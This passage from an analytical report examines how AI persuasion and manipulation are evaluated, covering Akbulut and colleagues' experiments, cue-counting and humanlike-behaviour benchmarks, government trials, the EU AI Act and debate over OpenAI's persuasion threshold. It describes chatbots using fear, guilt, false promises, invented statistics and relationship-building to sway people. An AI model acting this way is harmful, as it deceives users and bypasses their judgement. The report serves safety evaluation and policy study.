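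The petition result is also hard to separate from the change in opinion. The researchers always offered people a petition that matched their final view, and counted signatures for the chatbot's side. Suppose that half of all participants sign whatever they are offered, and that 60% of the chat group and 50% of the card group end up on the chatbot's side. Then 30% of the chat group and 25% of the card group sign a petition for that side. The odds of signing are 0.30/0.70 and 0.25/0.75, so the odds ratio, which is the measure Akbulut and colleagues report, is about 1.3. That would look like an effect on behaviour, although the chat had made nobody more likely to sign the petition they were offered. Offering everyone the same petition would avoid the problem.

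The cards were not written to match the conversations in length or content either, so the test measures the difference in effect between a persuasive chatbot and a particular set of cards. It can't show how much of that difference comes from interactivity.

Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one region may not hold in another. However, they pooled the chat and card groups for this analysis, so people in India may have been more or less willing to sign and spend regardless of which group they were in. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, more than it gives to cybersecurity, so the company evidently still takes the subject seriously.

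### Counting what a chatbot does

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive. A cheaper approach is to have another AI read a model's messages and count particular kinds of behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight kinds of manipulative cue this way, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one cue appeared in 30.3% of messages when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they only gave it a goal.

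Yet the two versions changed opinions on policy about equally well, with no detectable effect from more than tripling the cues. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to predict influence, though such messages may still be objectionable in themselves because they try to bypass a person's judgement. The eight cues also don't include ordinary false statements of fact, so a chatbot that calmly made up thirty statistics could get a low score, even though the experiments on claim density suggest that it might persuade a lot of people.

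Other benchmarks count humanlike behaviours. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues published one that covers 14 of them, including expressing empathy, building a relationship and claiming to have personal experiences. One AI plays the user and chats with the model under test, and other AIs check the transcript for each behaviour. Most of the behaviours appeared only after several turns, so a single-question test would have missed them. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk with a chatbot, and the behaviours predicted how humanlike it seemed to them. Google adapted the researchers' method for its own automated test.

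The benchmark therefore measures something close to a cause of apparent agency, which few other tests do. It doesn't measure persuasion, so a high score gives no indication of whether a model would persuade people more or put them on their guard.

### Public bodies and the law

The UK government's AI Security Institute has helped run several of the largest trials described earlier, including the British experiments on political opinions, the contest between AI and professional fundraisers, and the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. All used live conversation. Most measured attitudes or attachment, but the fundraising experiment measured real donations. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven areas of risk.

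Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that frightened someone into buying a useless £10 supplement would have manipulated them, but it probably wouldn't have violated this article.

A voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models accompanies the Act. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that draws mainly on the code and lists harmful manipulation as one of the four main risks. The code helps explain why OpenAI includes manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, even though it leaves persuasion out of the one it wrote for its own use.

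| Test | Format | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView test | One written reply | Raters' opinions of how persuasive it is |
| Anthropic's 2024 test | One written argument | Attitudes |
| Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro | Text chat against flashcards | Attitudes, petitions, donations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Text chat of at least five turns against cards | Attitudes, petitions, donations, investments, supplement trials |
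| Ibrahim and colleagues' benchmark | Text chat, mostly with a simulated user | Humanlike behaviour by the chatbot |
| UK AI Security Institute trials | Text chat, once or over four weeks | Attitudes, donations, attachment |

None of these tests used live voice or video.

### Which capabilities the tests cover

The most useful outcome to measure for photorealistic video is what people do when they are wrong about who is speaking or what has happened, since video mainly makes people surer that an event took place. A company could ask employees to agree in advance to unannounced security drills. Employees would then receive a fake payment request from their manager by email, in a recorded deepfake or in a live deepfake call, and researchers would count how many in each group paid without checking. Comparing the recording with the email would show what realism adds, and comparing the call with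 the recording would show what the ability to answer questions adds. The deepfake experiments described earlier measured memories, beliefs and voting intentions instead. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google will next study "audio, video, and image inputs". This may mean what a model can see and hear of the user, in which case the research would not cover a model that generates a convincing face.

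Testing the effect of live voice requires a simpler experiment, in which the same model makes the same request by voice or by text. If about a third of people sign a petition, a trial would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Moore and colleagues' comparison of voice and text was far smaller. A large AI company could easily afford a trial of the right size.

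Companies already test sustained dialogue, but they compare it with cards or short messages that contain different material. Google could improve its test cheaply by having another group read other participants' conversations. About two-thirds of the 10,101 people talked with the model, so thousands of transcripts exist. Measuring persuasion over weeks needs a separate trial. The eight-week experiment with covert arguments about basic income is a good template, although it measured only attitudes and how people used and rated the chatbot.

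Rapid delivery of claims is the best-tested capability here, because the UK AI Security Institute and its partners limited an AI to human speed and length and measured how much less persuasive it became. The next step would be to limit speed and length separately, then ask people for a signature or a donation. Providing information was the best strategy for changing opinions but had no advantage in getting people to sign petitions. Slowing a chatbot down might therefore reduce its effect on opinions more than its effect on signatures or donations, though nobody appears to have tested this.

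The evidence on personalisation conflicts. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that an AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, whereas the British experiments found only a small gain. The studies defined personalisation differently, and neither drew on the months of a person's own questions and worries that a long-term assistant has. Google's published tests recruit strangers online for a single session, so the model has no earlier conversations with them to use. To test the effect of memory, researchers could recruit people who already use an assistant, with their consent, and have it argue for a policy with its memory on or off. A third group could get an assistant with a stranger's memories, to check whether any gain comes from knowing the particular user.

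Tests of a simulated personality or relationship mostly measure only attachment. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot, the British participants thought of it more as a friend, but it never made a request that would show how much this friendship could influence them. In a final session, the warm and cold versions could both argue for the same policy and ask for the same donation, in the same words. If the warm version raised more money, the relationship would be the likely cause, because people had been randomly assigned to it. This would be one of the cheapest additions on the list to an existing trial, and it would test apparent agency much more directly than ratings of humanness do.

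Training a model to persuade is the hardest method to test responsibly, because the experiment produces the dangerous model. The UK institute's earlier British experiments found that training could make models up to 51% more persuasive, while instructions alone added at most 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models less accurate. The experiments measured opinion, so nobody knows what a model would learn if it were rewarded for getting signatures or payments. Google's manipulation test steers the model only with instructions. In its document for regulators, OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what others may achieve, and that caution seems especially appropriate here. Training doesn't always help, though, and the Zurich model trained on successful Reddit comments did worse than the untrained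 ones.

### Whether persuasion should have a threshold

Persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria less well than a biological weapon does. A harmful political campaign takes time, and other people can answer it. The measured effects also mostly fade. In the British follow-up, only about a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained after several months. Google accepts part of this argument, even though it has a threshold for manipulation. It recommends against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation, because harm from manipulation would build up slowly and society can defend itself.

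Rules on use can also distinguish between purposes, which a test of ability can't. A chatbot needs much the same ability to change someone's mind about a vaccine whether it is right or wrong. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society, regulators and its own usage policies.

Mowshowitz accepts that society has to do part of the work but thinks OpenAI should still track the risk, and objects that persuasion isn't on the new list of subjects for further research. When Mowshowitz asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, it recommended at least adding persuasion to that list, though a chatbot's opinion isn't much evidence. Monitoring is also limited because a company can watch only the conversations that pass through its own systems, not what people do with a model they have downloaded. Even within its own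 systems, it may see thousands of innocent-looking requests for text without knowing that they belong to one campaign.

Any threshold has to rely on mild substitutes for the harm it covers because, as Akbulut and colleagues rightly say, inducing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. But a test in which people give away part of a £3 bonus reveals little about whether a model could get them to empty a savings account, and someone has to guess how the two relate. Thresholds also tend to overlook harm that is small for each person. If a chatbot got one in 200 of its 50 million users to waste £20, 250,000 people would lose a total of £5 million. That is far below the $1 billion from a single incident that OpenAI gives as an example of severe harm, and perhaps no individual's loss would count as significant under the AI Act.

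Much of this disagreement is about which outcome matters. Laboratory tests will predict a gradual shift in public opinion badly, and monitoring which views the output of deployed models supports is probably the better tool for that danger. The case for testing before release is much stronger for actions that people can't take back, such as sending money or handing over a password. A single conversation can lead to such an action, the action isn't undone when the persuasive effect fades, and researchers can measure a harmless version of it directly. OpenAI's criterion of "instantaneous or irremediable" harm seems to fit these actions fairly well.
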